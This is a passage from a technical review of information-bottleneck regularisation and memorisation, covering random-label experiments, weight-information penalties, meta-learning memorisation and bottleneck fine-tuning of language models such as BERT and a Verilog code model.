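The results on CIFAR-100 with 2,000 training images, 4% of the usual number, show how little the choice of penalty mattered there.

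| Method | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 56.01 |
| Standard KL penalty | 57.95 |
| KL penalty with a prior for each class | 57.79 |
| Both KL penalties | 58.04 |
| Center Loss | 57.98 |
| Label smoothing | 57.14 |
| Stronger weight decay | 55.54 |
| Dropout | 55.50 |

On CIFAR-100, the standard KL penalty raised accuracy by almost 2 points, about four times the spread between runs. Adding the second KL penalty raised it by another 0.09 points, which is within the noise. Center Loss, which pulls each code toward its class average and does not penalise information, did as well as either. This suggests that the gain comes from compact class clusters, however they are produced. On BloodMNIST with 160 images, Center Loss reached 68.85%, about 2.4 points less than the two KL penalties together in the same comparison, so the penalties may add something beyond clustering there.

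A penalty can also worsen results when data are scarce. The same work applied the method to outlining glands in microscope images, where the network classifies every pixel. With eight training images, the class-specific penalty alone reduced the overlap between predicted and true outlines from 0.601 to 0.544. The standard penalty left it nearly unchanged, at 0.604.

The penalty improves accuracy most on small training sets, but these sets also have the smallest difference between the information needed to identify a class and that needed to identify an image. The difference is 2 bits with four images per class and 4.3 bits with 20. The penalties that improved accuracy on these sets would have to limit the code to barely more information than the label's entropy before they could prevent it from identifying individual training images.

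### Choosing β in practice

Most researchers train a network for each of several values of β and keep the best. They usually space the values by factors of ten, since useful values differ by orders of magnitude. Kudo and colleagues tried 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻² in factors of ten, then 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. In the experiments above, the best values range from 0.0001 for the standard penalty on CIFAR-100 to 0.01 on the ImageNet features. The best value may depend on the amount of training data, even within one data set. On BloodMNIST, *Rethinking the Information Bottleneck* uses 0.003 for the standard penalty with the full training set and about 0.0013 with four images per class.

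β should be chosen on validation data separate from the final test data, which not all of these studies had. The choice also depends on the metric, because accuracy often changes little over a wide range of β, whereas the loss and the calibration error are more sensitive. When Kudo and colleagues selected β for calibration, they excluded any network with a validation accuracy of 50% or less, because a nearly collapsed network can be well calibrated but useless. Training is also random, so if each β is run only once and the differences are a few tenths of a point, the best result may be due to luck.

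Instead of sweeping β, one can use the single-run method and fit β as a continuous quantity on validation data after training. Kudo and colleagues also describe a method by Rodríguez Gálvez and colleagues that lets the user specify the number of bits and reach it in one run. The user still has to find out how many bits the task needs, but Fano's inequality gives a starting point, and a target in bits is easier to compare between networks than a value of β.

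None of these procedures selects for less memorisation. Validation accuracy is close to its best over a wide range of β, and settings within that range can differ greatly in how much information the code may carry. On MNIST, the KL penalty ranged from about 10 bits to on the order of 100 across the values of β that gave good accuracy. The largest β that does not measurably reduce validation accuracy is therefore a better choice for limiting memorisation than the β with the highest score.

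## Experiments with wrong labels and with memorisable tasks

Accuracy on new images is only indirect evidence of whether a network has memorised its training data. Harutyunyan notes that in some learning problems a model can fit wrong labels with little effect on its test error, although in typical deep learning the effect is large. A more direct method is to put something in the training set that a network can get right only by storing it, such as a wrong label. These experiments support penalising the information in the weights more clearly than penalising the information in the code. The code penalty stopped networks from learning random labels in one study, but in another it sometimes failed, probably because the code could hold the memorised answers in very few bits.

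### Measuring memorised labels

Ordinary networks still memorise random labels easily. In *Memorization in image classification* (2026), 20 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 images with random labels fitted the training set almost perfectly, while their test accuracy stayed near chance. Their predictions on new images became more confident during training and differed more between networks.

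When only some labels are wrong, the simplest measure is the share of mislabelled examples for which the network gives the planted label. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, add a measure in terms of information. With Y for the true label, Ỹ for the planted label and Ŷ for the prediction, it is

$$\frac{I(\hat{Y};\tilde{Y}\,|\,Y)}{H(\tilde{Y}\,|\,Y)}$$

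The value is 0 if the predictions give no information about the planted labels beyond what the true class gives, and 1 if they determine the planted labels completely. A network that reproduces the labels of the four photographs from earlier, including the cat labelled "dog", scores 1, although its residual information is zero.

In 89 training runs on MNIST, the measure rose on the training set as the networks fitted the wrong labels. It stayed near zero on test images with newly drawn wrong labels, which the networks could not have stored. The measure can also detect memorisation that the simple share misses. If a network always answered with the class after the planted one, it would never match a planted label, but every planted label could be worked out from its answers.

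Poor test accuracy is a less reliable sign of memorisation. When Baygorrea and Gomes replaced every label with a wrong one, test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. Images of the digit 7, for example, carried every label except 7, so the networks learned a general rule for avoiding the right answer. Their predictions on new images still contained information about the true digit.

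### Random labels and a penalty on the code

Fischer repeated Zhang and colleagues' random-label experiment with a bottleneck, using Fashion-MNIST images that each had a fixed random label. The encoder was a convolutional network with a four-component code and no other regulariser. Fischer compared deterministic networks with two kinds of bottleneck network, one with the standard KL penalty and a learned prior, the other with the penalty on residual information. The bottleneck networks were trained with ρ from 0 to 7, which corresponds to β from 0.5 down to about 0.001.

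The deterministic networks always learned the random labels, starting after about 40 passes through the data. With ρ below 6, or β above about 0.0025, neither kind of bottleneck network learned anything in 100 passes. This implies that some of the networks with weaker penalties memorised the labels, but Fischer gives no figures for them.

Accuracy on clean data did not fall over most of this range. With the true labels, both bottlenecks were more accurate than the deterministic network, and the residual penalty was better than the standard one at every strength. The standard penalty was noticeably less accurate at β = 0.5, while the residual penalty kept high accuracy there and lost much of it only at about 0.73. Over a wide range of β on Fashion-MNIST, then, networks classified clean images well and did not learn random labels.

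Fischer also trained a much larger network on CIFAR-10 with its true labels, using a variant of the residual penalty. The best of three runs reached 97.51% accuracy at β = 0.5 and 97.06% at β ≈ 0.007. On CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, the same two networks reached 93.6% and 91.9%.

The random-label result is better than the bottleneck objective predicts. Kirsch and colleagues show that maximising the objective is the same as minimising

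$$H(Y|Z) + \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,I(X;Z|Y)$$

for β below 1. As with the mislabelled cat, a code that holds only the given labels makes both terms zero, so a network that memorised all the random labels would score better than one that learned nothing. The code also had enough room. With true labels and β = 0.5, Fischer's codes carried about 3.3 bits, which is also enough to name a random label.

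The protection therefore probably comes from the early stages of training. With true labels, a feature that splits the clothes into two groups of five classes gives the code 1 bit about the image and 1 bit about the label. With random labels, any simple feature matches the labels only by chance. For 60,000 images and ten classes, an arbitrary one-bit feature carries on average about 0.0001 bits about the random labels, while its penalty at β = 0.0025 is 0.0025 bits, more than 20 times as much. Training can find features that match the labels better by chance, but the penalty discourages each of them until the network has learned to pick out individual images, and by then the code may already have collapsed.

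If this explanation is right, the protection should be weaker when most labels are correct, as they usually are in practice. The correct labels would teach the network a useful code with a cluster for each class. To memorise a wrong label, the encoder would only have to move one image from its own cluster to another. The code would still carry about 3.3 bits, so the penalty would hardly change. Fischer's experiment does not test this, because all of its labels were random.

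### Random labels and a penalty on the weights

Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, penalise the information in the weights instead. With w for the weights and D for the training set of N examples, their loss is

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} -\log q(y_n|x_n,w) + \beta\, I(w;D)$$

A decomposition of the cross-entropy into four terms motivates the penalty. Three of them can only increase the loss: the errors that would remain even with full knowledge of the data's distribution, the information about that distribution that the weights miss, and the inefficiency of the model. The fourth, the information that the weights have memorised about the particular training labels, is subtracted, so a network can lower its cross-entropy by memorising. The penalty offsets that gain.

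For random labels, the theory predicts that memorisation stops when β reaches 1, whatever the number of images or the architecture. Storing one of ten equally likely labels takes 2.30 nats. It lowers the cross-entropy by 2.30 nats and raises the penalty by 2.30β, so it reduces the total loss only if β is below 1.

True labels differ from random ones because one rule can predict the labels of many images. Suppose that a good rule for classifying images takes 20,000 nats to store. With 50,000 training images and β = 3, the penalty is 1.2 nats per image, and the rule can lower the cross-entropy by up to 2.3 nats per image, so learning it lowers the total loss. Memorising a random label at the same β adds a penalty of 6.9 nats and lowers the cross-entropy by 2.3. With only 5,000 images, the penalty for the rule rises to 12 nats per image, and learning it would raise the total loss.

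A penalty on the code cannot distinguish true labels from random ones, because either kind takes up 3.32 bits of the code, however many images there are. This penalty applies to each image separately, whereas a penalty on the weights applies once to what the network has learned from all the images.

Nobody can compute I(w;D) exactly for a real network, so Achille and Soatto use a bound like the one for the code. They multiply each weight by random noise, learn how much noise the weights can tolerate, and penalise the KL divergence from a fixed prior over the weights. Their choice of prior defines the total only up to a constant, so only differences between networks are meaningful.

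A small version of AlexNet, trained on CIFAR-10 images with random labels, changed sharply from fitting the labels to not fitting them near β = 1. This was tested with training sets of several sizes. Two other architectures, trained on 10,000 images, also made this change at some β below 1. The β at which it happened was similar in all three, which is good evidence that information in the weights is the quantity that matters here.

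They also measured how much information memorisation takes. With 30,000 images and β = 0.1, replacing all the true labels with random ones raised the information in the weights by about 3 nats per image, close to the 2.30 nats needed to specify each random label. The total increase was about 90,000 nats, or 130,000 bits.

On true labels, the network fitted the data without much overfitting over a wide range of β above 1. Test accuracy was highest near β = 1. Achille and Soatto plot these accuracies but don't list them, so they can't be compared in percentage points with those of Fischer's networks.

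### Training on predicted gradients

The label-noise method in Harutyunyan's thesis first appeared in Harutyunyan, Reing and colleagues (2020), *Improving Generalization by Controlling Label-Noise Information in Neural Network Weights*. It limits I(w;y|x), the information that the weights contain about the training labels beyond what the images determine. Fano's inequality again relates this quantity to errors, this time on the training set. If 80% of MNIST labels are wrong, each chosen at random from the nine incorrect classes, fitting all the labels takes 3.26 bits per image. A network whose weights contain no information about the noise must disagree with at least 80% of the given labels, and one whose weights contain 1 bit per image must disagree with at least 40.5%.

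Without memorisation, training accuracy can therefore be at most 20%. In tests with a fully connected network, ordinary training soon pushed training accuracy above 20%, even with dropout or weight decay, and accuracy on clean validation images fell.

Harutyunyan and colleagues first tried adding a penalty to the usual loss, but it had too little effect on the weights. Their main method, LIMIT, keeps the labels away from the classifier.

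1. The classifier computes its class scores for a batch of images.
2. A second network, which receives the images but not their labels, predicts the gradient that the labels would produce at the classifier's output.
3. The classifier updates its weights with the predicted gradient only.
4. The second network compares its prediction with the true gradient, which does depend on the labels, and updates its own weights. A penalty on the size of the predicted gradients limits how much they can convey.

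The guarantee that no label information reaches the classifier holds only if the second network's weights do not depend on the labels, but in practice they do, so the second network could memorise the wrong labels and pass them to the classifier. Harutyunyan and colleagues found the size penalty in the last step essential for preventing this.

The table gives percentage accuracy on clean test images. The LIMIT results are for the version that assumes Laplace-distributed errors in the gradients. For CIFAR and Clothing1M, the second network started from a classifier trained in the ordinary way.

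| Training data | Share of wrong labels | Ordinary training | LIMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0% | 99.2 | 99.3 |
| MNIST | 50% | 97.2 | 99.0 |
| MNIST | 80% | 87.2 | 97.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 92.7 | 93.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 81.0 | 90.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 38.8 | 44.3 |
| CIFAR-10, similar classes confused | 40% | 81.8 | 90.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 40% | 44.9 | 60.8 |
| Clothing1M | about 40%, real errors | 68.9 | 70.5 |

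The method did not reduce accuracy when all the labels were correct, and it raised accuracy by 8 to 16 points on the CIFAR sets with 40% wrong labels. It helped much less on CIFAR-10 with 80% wrong labels, and it gained little on Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing pictures with naturally occurring labelling mistakes. These mistakes depend on what a picture shows, so a network can learn some of them as general patterns. A rival loss function designed for noisy labels reached 71.2% there, slightly more than this version of LIMIT.

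Adding random noise to the gradients, a cruder way to limit the information in them, reduced accuracy on MNIST with 80% wrong labels. Gaussian noise lowered it from 87.2% to 85.3%, and Laplace noise lowered it to 74.5%.

Some memorised material can also be removed from the weights after training. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) describes networks trained on CIFAR-10 plus 500 images of pure noise, each with a random label. Projecting the first layer's weights onto selected directions left accuracy on the noise images at about 30%, while accuracy on the real images reached its maximum. Guessing gives 10%, so the projection removed much of the memorised material but not all. This method doesn't limit memorisation during training, but it is consistent with the view that memorised labels are stored in the weights.

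### Tasks that a network can solve without their examples

Harutyunyan and colleagues point out that Yin and colleagues penalise a similar quantity in meta-learning, where a model may memorise its training tasks and ignore the examples given with each one.

Yin and colleagues treat each object in their pose-prediction experiment as one task. The input is a picture of the object on a table, and the answer is its rotation from a reference pose that is fixed for that object. For an unfamiliar object, the picture alone is not enough because the reference pose is unknown. The network has to infer it from example pictures labelled with their angles. With only 50 training objects, however, a network can memorise all the reference poses and ignore the examples.

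Few-shot image classifiers usually avoid this problem because their designers shuffle the labels. Dogs are class 1 in one task and class 3 in another, so no single function can solve both tasks. Yin and colleagues call such tasks mutually exclusive. Shuffling is not always possible, and Yin and colleagues give the example of a system that suggests prescriptions, where each patient is a task and the patient's medical history provides the examples. A designer cannot assign drugs to symptoms at random, so the system may memorise its training patients and ignore a new patient's history.

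Their definition of complete memorisation is

$$I(\hat{Y};D\,|\,X,\theta)=0$$

where X is the test input, Ŷ the prediction, D the task's examples and θ the weights learned from all the training tasks. Once we know the input and the weights, the examples make no difference to the prediction.

The definition is useful only for tasks in which the input does not determine the answer, such as those with new objects. For a training object, the picture determines the angle, so even a network that uses its examples perfectly gives one fixed answer per picture and scores zero, as a memorising network does. In practice, a better check is to measure accuracy on the training tasks before the network has seen their examples. High accuracy at that point means that the network has stored the answers.

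### How a bottleneck should push the network toward the examples

The method puts a noisy code Z between the test input and the prediction, while the task's examples reach the prediction by a separate path with no bottleneck. The aim is to show that a small code forces the prediction to depend on the examples. All quantities below are for fixed weights θ.

The prediction depends only on the code and the examples, so I(Ŷ;X|D,Z) = 0. Writing the information that X and D jointly carry about the prediction in two ways gives

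$$I(\hat{Y};D|Z) = I(X;\hat{Y}|Z) + I(\hat{Y};D|X,Z) \ge I(X;\hat{Y}|Z)$$

The same chain rule, applied to the input, the code and the prediction, gives

$$I(X;\hat{Y}|Z) = I(X;\hat{Y}) - I(X;Z) + I(X;Z|\hat{Y}) \ge I(X;\hat{Y}) - I(X;Z)$$

The KL penalty is an upper bound on I(X;Z), so

$$I(\hat{Y};D|Z) \;\ge\; I(X;\hat{Y}) - \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z|x)\,\|\,r(z)\big)$$

For example, if the prediction carries 5 bits about the test input and the penalty is 3 bits, at least 2 bits must come through the examples. The examples can supply them because they belong to the same task as the input. Yin and colleagues then replace I(X;Ŷ), which is hard to maximise directly, with the ordinary training loss. The result is the usual variational bottleneck loss, with the examples as an extra input to the decoder.

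Their alternative penalises the weights that process the input before the network uses the task's examples. These weights have a Gaussian distribution with learned means and variances, and the penalty is its KL divergence from a standard Gaussian. The weights that adapt to the examples are not penalised, so the network can still learn a complicated way of using those examples.

### Results on curves, poses and characters

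Yin and colleagues tested two kinds of meta-learner. MAML learns starting weights from which a few steps of gradient descent on a new task's examples should solve the task. A conditional neural process (CNP) turns the examples into a summary vector and feeds it to the predictor.

The first problem was to predict points on sine curves of different heights. In training, the input included a marker that showed which of 20 heights applied, so the networks could ignore the examples. In testing, the heights varied continuously and the marker was random. The table gives the mean squared error on new curves in two settings, averaged over five runs.

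| Method | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| MAML, penalty on the code | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| MAML, penalty on the weights | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| CNP | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| CNP, penalty on the code | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| CNP, penalty on the weights | 0.11 | 0.09 |

Here the two penalties worked equally well, and both reduced the CNP's error by at least a factor of eight. With the weight penalty, the weights attached to the marker ended up close to zero, so the network had to infer the height from the examples.

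The pose problem used 50 objects for training and 15 others for testing, with 15 examples per task. The angles ran from 0 to 10. If they are evenly spread, always guessing 5 gives a mean squared error of about 8.3.

| Method | Squared error on new objects |
|---|---|
| CNP | 8.48 |
| CNP, weight decay on all weights | 6.86 |
| CNP, KL penalty on all weights | 7.73 |
| CNP, KL penalty on the encoder's weights | 2.89 |
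| MAML | 5.39 |
| MAML, KL penalty on the encoder's weights | 2.26 |
| One network for all objects, then fine-tuning | 7.33 |

The plain CNP did no better than guessing. The same kind of KL penalty hardly helped when it covered every weight instead of only some, probably because it also made the examples harder to use. The networks memorised when the penalty strength β was small, and stored too little to do the task at all when it was large.

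The classification experiments used Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, and MiniImagenet, a set of photographs. Yin and colleagues gave each class the same label in every training task, so that memorising the labels could work. The table compares plain MAML with MAML under the weight penalty. The last two columns give accuracy on the training tasks before the network had seen any examples. All figures are percentages.

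| Task | New classes, plain | New classes, penalised | Before examples, plain | Before examples, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, 20 classes, 1 example each | 7.8 | 83.3 | 99.2 | 5.0 |
| Omniglot, 20 classes, 5 examples each | 50.7 | 94.1 | 45.1 | 5.0 |
| MiniImagenet, 5 classes, 1 example each | 26.3 | 43.6 | 99.4 | 20.0 |
| MiniImagenet, 5 classes, 5 examples each | 41.6 | 53.8 | 21.0 | 20.2 |

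With one example per class, plain MAML had stored nearly all the training answers, and its accuracy before it was given the examples fell to chance with the weight penalty. This is the clearest evidence that the penalty prevents memorisation. In the last row, plain MAML was already near chance before it was given the examples, so it had not stored the answers, but the penalty still added 12 points. Some of the improvement must therefore come from ordinary regularisation.

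The penalised network's accuracy on photographs was still modest. It was only about 3 points higher than the accuracy from matching each picture to its nearest neighbour among the examples, which was 41.1% with one example per class and 51.0% with five.

### Storing the answer in the code

The penalty on the code had worked for the sine curves but was unreliable on the pose problem, because memorisation depended on the learning rate. Among the networks with this penalty, those with lower training loss had higher error on new objects, so choosing a network by its training loss would select one that had memorised. With the weight penalty, networks with lower training loss also had lower error on new objects. Yin and colleagues used only the weight penalty in their remaining comparisons, so they give no table of errors for the code penalty on poses or characters.

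They hypothesise that the encoder works out the answer itself and puts only the answer in the code. Suppose each question has ten equally likely answers.

1. The encoder recognises the training task from the input, looks up the stored answer in its weights, and writes it into the code.
2. The answer takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, so I(X;Z) is 3.32 bits.
3. The decoder copies the answer, so I(X;Ŷ) is also 3.32 bits.
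4. The lower bound on the use of the examples is at most 3.32 − 3.32 = 0 bits, so the network satisfies it without using them.
5. At β = 0.01, an ideal penalty adds 0.033 bits to the loss, and the stored answer saves up to 3.32 bits of cross-entropy.

The real KL penalty is larger because the codes do not match the prior, but not by enough to matter. In Kudo and colleagues' idealised solution, a ten-class code at β = 0.1 has a penalty of 15 bits, which adds 1.5 bits to the loss. This is less than half of the reduction in loss from encoding the answer.

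A larger β does not solve the problem, because a network that uses its examples may need a bigger code than one that has memorised. In the Omniglot experiment, a memorising network has to encode one of 20 labels, which takes 4.3 bits. A network that compares the test character with the examples has no advance information about which other characters will appear, so its code may need to identify the character among all 1,200 in the training set, which takes 10.2 bits. A stronger penalty on the code could therefore push the network toward memorising.

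The penalty on the weights, by contrast, discourages memorisation. Storing a label for each of 1,200 characters takes about 5,200 bits, in addition to whatever the network needs to recognise them. A network that relies on its examples does not need to store these labels. In both the random-label and meta-learning experiments, each memorised answer is short but the full list of answers is long, and only the penalty on the weights depends on the length of the list.

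This failure is not inevitable. On the sine curves, the encoder could also have worked out the answer from the height marker and stored it in the code, but the code penalty led both kinds of meta-learner to use the examples. A network can reach either solution, and when only the code is penalised, the outcome seems to depend on the details of training.

### Changing the tasks instead

Another remedy is to make the answer impossible to memorise from the input alone. In *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation*, Rajendran, Irpan and Jang (2020) use the same random key to change the labels of a task's examples and test questions. For classification, the key is a random ordering of the labels, and for regression it can be a random number added to every answer in the task. The network can recover the key only from the examples. They prove that the key's entropy adds to the uncertainty about the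 answer given the input, as long as the change is reversible. With five shuffled classes, an encoder that has only the test picture has no information about the answer, so storing a memorised label in its code does not help.

Rajendran and colleagues tested shuffling on MiniImagenet with five classes and one example per class. MAML reached 30% accuracy with fixed labels. Shuffling the labels within the same groups of classes raised this to 43%, and also mixing the classes into new groups raised it to 46%. The 43% is close to the 43.6% that Yin and colleagues reached with the weight penalty and no shuffling, though the two sets of experiments had different baselines. Rajendran and colleagues also report large additional gains from combining changed labels with the information penalties.

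Two of their findings suggest that the earlier comparisons made memorisation look more severe than it has to be. On Omniglot with five classes, all their MAML networks reached 98% on new characters if training stopped early, even with fixed labels. On the pose problem, plain MAML did substantially better without weight decay. Part of the gap between plain and penalised MAML may therefore come from the baseline's settings.

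Later methods have also focused on the tasks or the weights. *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness* (2021) proposes a regulariser for tasks with fixed labels and reports an accuracy gain of about 36% on Omniglot. *Improving Generalization in Meta-Learning via Meta-Gradient Augmentation* (2023) attributes the problem to redundant memories in the network while it adapts to a task. It proposes pruning the network at that stage so that it must work out its predictions again from the examples.

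Changing the labels is simple and effective when the labels are arbitrary, as class numbers are. It does not help with the prescription system, because a drug's name has a fixed meaning. In such cases a penalty on the weights is the better supported choice, and a penalty on the code needs a separate check of how well the model answers before it has seen any examples.

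## Fine-tuning language models with a bottleneck

Fine-tuning takes a language model already trained on a vast amount of text and trains it further on a much smaller set of examples for a particular task. The model can easily overfit, because it has far more parameters than the new examples can determine. Several groups have therefore added an information bottleneck during fine-tuning. Scores usually rose by a few points at most, though one study of code generation reported gains of more than 20 points on some measures. All of these studies evaluate the method by task performance, and none shows that the bottleneck reduced memorisation.

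### Small training sets

In an early study, *Variational Information Bottleneck for Effective Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*, Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2021) used BERT, a language model that turns a sentence into a vector. They gave a new classifier only a noisy code of this vector and fine-tuned the whole network with the standard KL penalty. With 200 training examples, accuracy rose by 0.7 to 4.1 points on four text datasets. With 6,000, the change ranged from a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 1.1.

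More than half of the benefit came from the extra layer rather than the penalty. On RTE, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, plain BERT reached 67.9% accuracy. Adding the layer without the penalty (β = 0), so that it only compresses the sentence into fewer numbers, raised accuracy to 69.6%. The full method reached 70.5%.

The penalty seemed to remove shortcuts. In datasets of sentence pairs, the second sentence alone often gives away the answer because of how annotators wrote it. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues froze their trained encoders and fitted a new classifier to the second sentence only. The classifier was right 53.7% of the time with plain BERT's vectors and 36.7% with the bottleneck's codes, where chance is 33%. But many examples share such a shortcut, so we can learn little from this result about whether the model stores individual examples.

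### A bottleneck for many vectors

A single code suits a classifier that reads one vector, but a transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, represents a text with one vector per token (a word or part of a word). Its attention layers retrieve information by taking weighted averages of these vectors. If each vector has its own bottleneck, an attention layer has no direct way to use fewer vectors.

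In *A Variational AutoEncoder for Transformers with Nonparametric Variational Information Bottleneck*, Henderson and Fehr (2022) proposed a version of the bottleneck, NVIB, that limits both the number of vectors and the information in each. It replaces the vectors that an attention layer reads with a weighted set of noisy ones.

1. For each input vector, the layer computes a mean, a variance and a pseudo-count. The pseudo-count sets how much weight the vector tends to get.
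2. The layer adds one uninformative entry with mean 0, variance 1 and pseudo-count 1, which comes from the prior.
3. During training, it draws a noisy vector from each Gaussian.
4. It also draws random weights that add up to 1 from a Dirichlet distribution, in which the expected weights are proportional to the pseudo-counts.
5. The attention layer reads the noisy vectors and favours those with larger weights.

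Suppose a text has two tokens with pseudo-counts 8 and 1, and the prior's uninformative entry has pseudo-count 1. The expected weights are then 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the first weight has a standard deviation of about 0.12 across draws. If the tokens' pseudo-counts are instead 80 and 10, the expected weights are 0.88, 0.11 and 0.01, and the standard deviation of the first falls to about 0.03. Larger pseudo-counts therefore reduce both the noise and the attention to the uninformative entry.

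In the form that Fehr (2025), in *Nonparametric Variational Information Bottleneck*, uses for fine-tuning, the attention that a query q pays to entry i is proportional to

$$\pi_i\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|q-z_i\|^2}{2\sqrt{d}}\Big)$$

where πᵢ is the entry's weight, zᵢ its noisy vector and d the number of components. An entry with zero weight drops out completely. The training loss has two penalties:

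$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_D L_D + \lambda_G L_G$$

L_G is a KL penalty that pulls each vector's Gaussian toward the prior, as in the ordinary bottleneck. L_D is a KL penalty on the weights, which makes them noisier and pushes some pseudo-counts to zero. Increasing either λ increases compression, as increasing β does.

### What NVIB adds to fine-tuning

In *Nonparametric Variational Regularisation of Pretrained Transformers* (2023), Fehr and Henderson first added NVIB layers to pretrained models without further training. This improved summarisation and translation of unfamiliar kinds of text in most settings. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Models with NVIB for Improved Generalisation* (2025), Fehr, Baia and colleagues then trained the layers together with the rest of the model. They initialised the layers to leave the pretrained model's behaviour almost unchanged, and let the penalties change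 it during training.

The table gives some of the results that Fehr and colleagues report. Higher is better in every row.

| Task | No regulariser | Dropout | NVIB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech quality, correlation with listeners' ratings | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Identifying a spoken language, F1 score | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Predicting missing links in a graph, mean reciprocal rank | 0.164 | 0.162 | 0.167 |
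| The same, correct link ranked first | 0.100 | 0.097 | 0.103 |

NVIB matched dropout on speech quality. It led by 0.01 on language identification, which is less than the reported spread of 0.02. Only the graph task used a language model, a very small version of BERT, and the gain there was also small. The comparison slightly favours NVIB, since Fehr tried eight penalty strengths for each task but only one dropout rate.

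These models use the means of the Gaussians and the expected weights at test time, so the bound on the information in a prediction does not apply to them. *Differential Privacy for Transformer Embeddings with Nonparametric Variational Information Bottleneck* (El Zein and Henderson, 2026) keeps the noise at test time and removes the skip connection that normally carries the original vectors around the attention layer. Its aim is to share a text's vectors without revealing the text, but it also reports accuracy on standard language tasks with BERT. The STS-B row measures how well the model judges similarity between sentences and is a correlation multiplied by 100. The other rows are percentages.

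| Task | Plain BERT | Dropout and weight decay | Separate bottleneck for each token | NVIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 81.2 | 82.4 | 81.1 | 83.0 |
| STS-B (similarity) | 86.0 | 85.7 | 83.6 | 85.2 |
| RTE (inference) | 65.9 | 66.3 | 64.1 | 64.8 |
| QNLI (inference) | 89.0 | 89.7 | 87.1 | 89.5 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 92.9 | 91.9 | 92.3 | 91.7 |

NVIB did better than a separate bottleneck for each token on four of the five tasks, but it beat dropout and weight decay only on MRPC. The separate bottlenecks scored below plain BERT on all three tasks where Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues had found gains. Those gains came from using a single code for the whole sentence and no noise at test time, so they may depend on that set-up.

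The layer that El Zein and colleagues use against the extraction of books is also an NVIB layer.

### The memorisation barrier

*Breaking Memorization Barriers in LLM Code Fine-Tuning via Information Bottleneck* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports by far the largest gains. Its main experiment fine-tunes DeepSeek-Coder-7B-Instruct-v1.5, a code model with seven billion parameters, on OriGen, a set of 222,075 instructions paired with programs in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. The study uses LoRA, which reduces the compute needed for fine-tuning by freezing the original weights and training small matrices added to them.

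Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary fine-tuning works poorly here because the base model has already memorised much of the fine-tuning data. Training then starts in a poor local optimum, where small changes to the weights bring no improvement, and the usual loss does not get the model out of it. They call this the "memorization barrier". It differs from the usual worry that the model will memorise its examples during fine-tuning.

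They measure memorisation with the Min-K% score, which other researchers developed to detect whether a text was in a model's pretraining data. The score uses only the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probabilities.

1. Run the model over the text and record the probability it gives to each actual token.
2. Keep the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities. Wang and colleagues use K = 20.
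3. Average the negative logarithms of those probabilities. A low score means that even the hardest tokens were easy, which they take as a sign of memorisation.

For a program of ten tokens, the score depends on the two least likely tokens. The score is 1.50 if their probabilities are 0.5 and 0.1, and 0.16 if they are 0.9 and 0.8.

On OriGen, the base model's scores overlapped heavily with those of the model after ordinary fine-tuning. Both sets of scores indicated much stronger memorisation than the base model's scores on TOFU, a set of invented author profiles that could not have been in any model's pretraining data. Wang and colleagues conclude that the base model had memorised much of the code before fine-tuning began.

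This evidence is weak, because the score measures how predictable a text is, and memorisation is only one reason for a text to be predictable. Code is full of fixed keywords and standard patterns, which a model can predict in a program it has never seen, while profiles of invented people are full of names and dates that it could not predict. Newly written Verilog would be a fairer comparison than these profiles. The overlap between the base and fine-tuned models could also mean that fine-tuning changed the model's predictions only a little.

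An experiment with pruned data is better evidence for the barrier. Wang and colleagues removed the 10% of examples with the strongest signs of memorisation and fine-tuned normally on the rest, and the success rate for single attempts rose substantially. However, the model already predicted the removed examples best, so removing them may have helped only because training then concentrated on harder material. They do not report the effect of removing a random 10%, which would show whether the choice of examples matters.

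### A penalty at layer 20

The proposed remedy adds a second branch to the model. At layer 20, a small encoder turns the hidden vector h(x) into a Gaussian distribution over codes z, and the model also learns to predict the program from a sampled code. The complete loss is

$$J = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(y|x)\big] + \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|h(x))\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(y|z)\big]\Big)$$

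The first term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. The weight α scales the whole bottleneck part, and β scales the label term within it, which is the loss for predicting the label from the code. A larger β therefore means less compression. On OriGen, α is 0.1 and β is 0.02, so the ordinary loss has a weight of 1, the KL penalty 0.1, and the label term only 0.002.

The first term, the ordinary loss, trains the model to predict the program directly from the input, without requiring the prediction to pass through the noisy layer. Wang and colleagues do not say whether the finished model uses the noisy layer's code when it writes programs. If it doesn't, the KL penalty does not limit how much information the model's output can carry about its input, and can affect the model only by changing how its weights are trained.

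Another problem is that, within the bottleneck part of the loss, the KL penalty counts 50 times as much as prediction, which corresponds to β = 50 in the convention of Alemi and colleagues. When β is above 1, the best code is collapsed, and once the encoder had collapsed, the penalty would stop affecting layer 20. This assumes that the penalty is summed over the components of the code. Averaging over several thousand components would bring the effective β well below 1, and Wang and colleagues do not specify whether they summed or averaged.

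The branch evidently had some effect, because the fine-tuned models differ. Wang and colleagues paired the most memorised examples with the least memorised ones and compared their hidden vectors at layer 20. Ordinary fine-tuning pushed the two groups further apart than they were in the base model. With the penalty, both the distance and the angle between them fell by more than half, which Wang and colleagues interpret as the model treating the two groups more equally. But training can also shrink distances by scaling all the vectors down, and angles by adding the same component to all of them, without removing any information.

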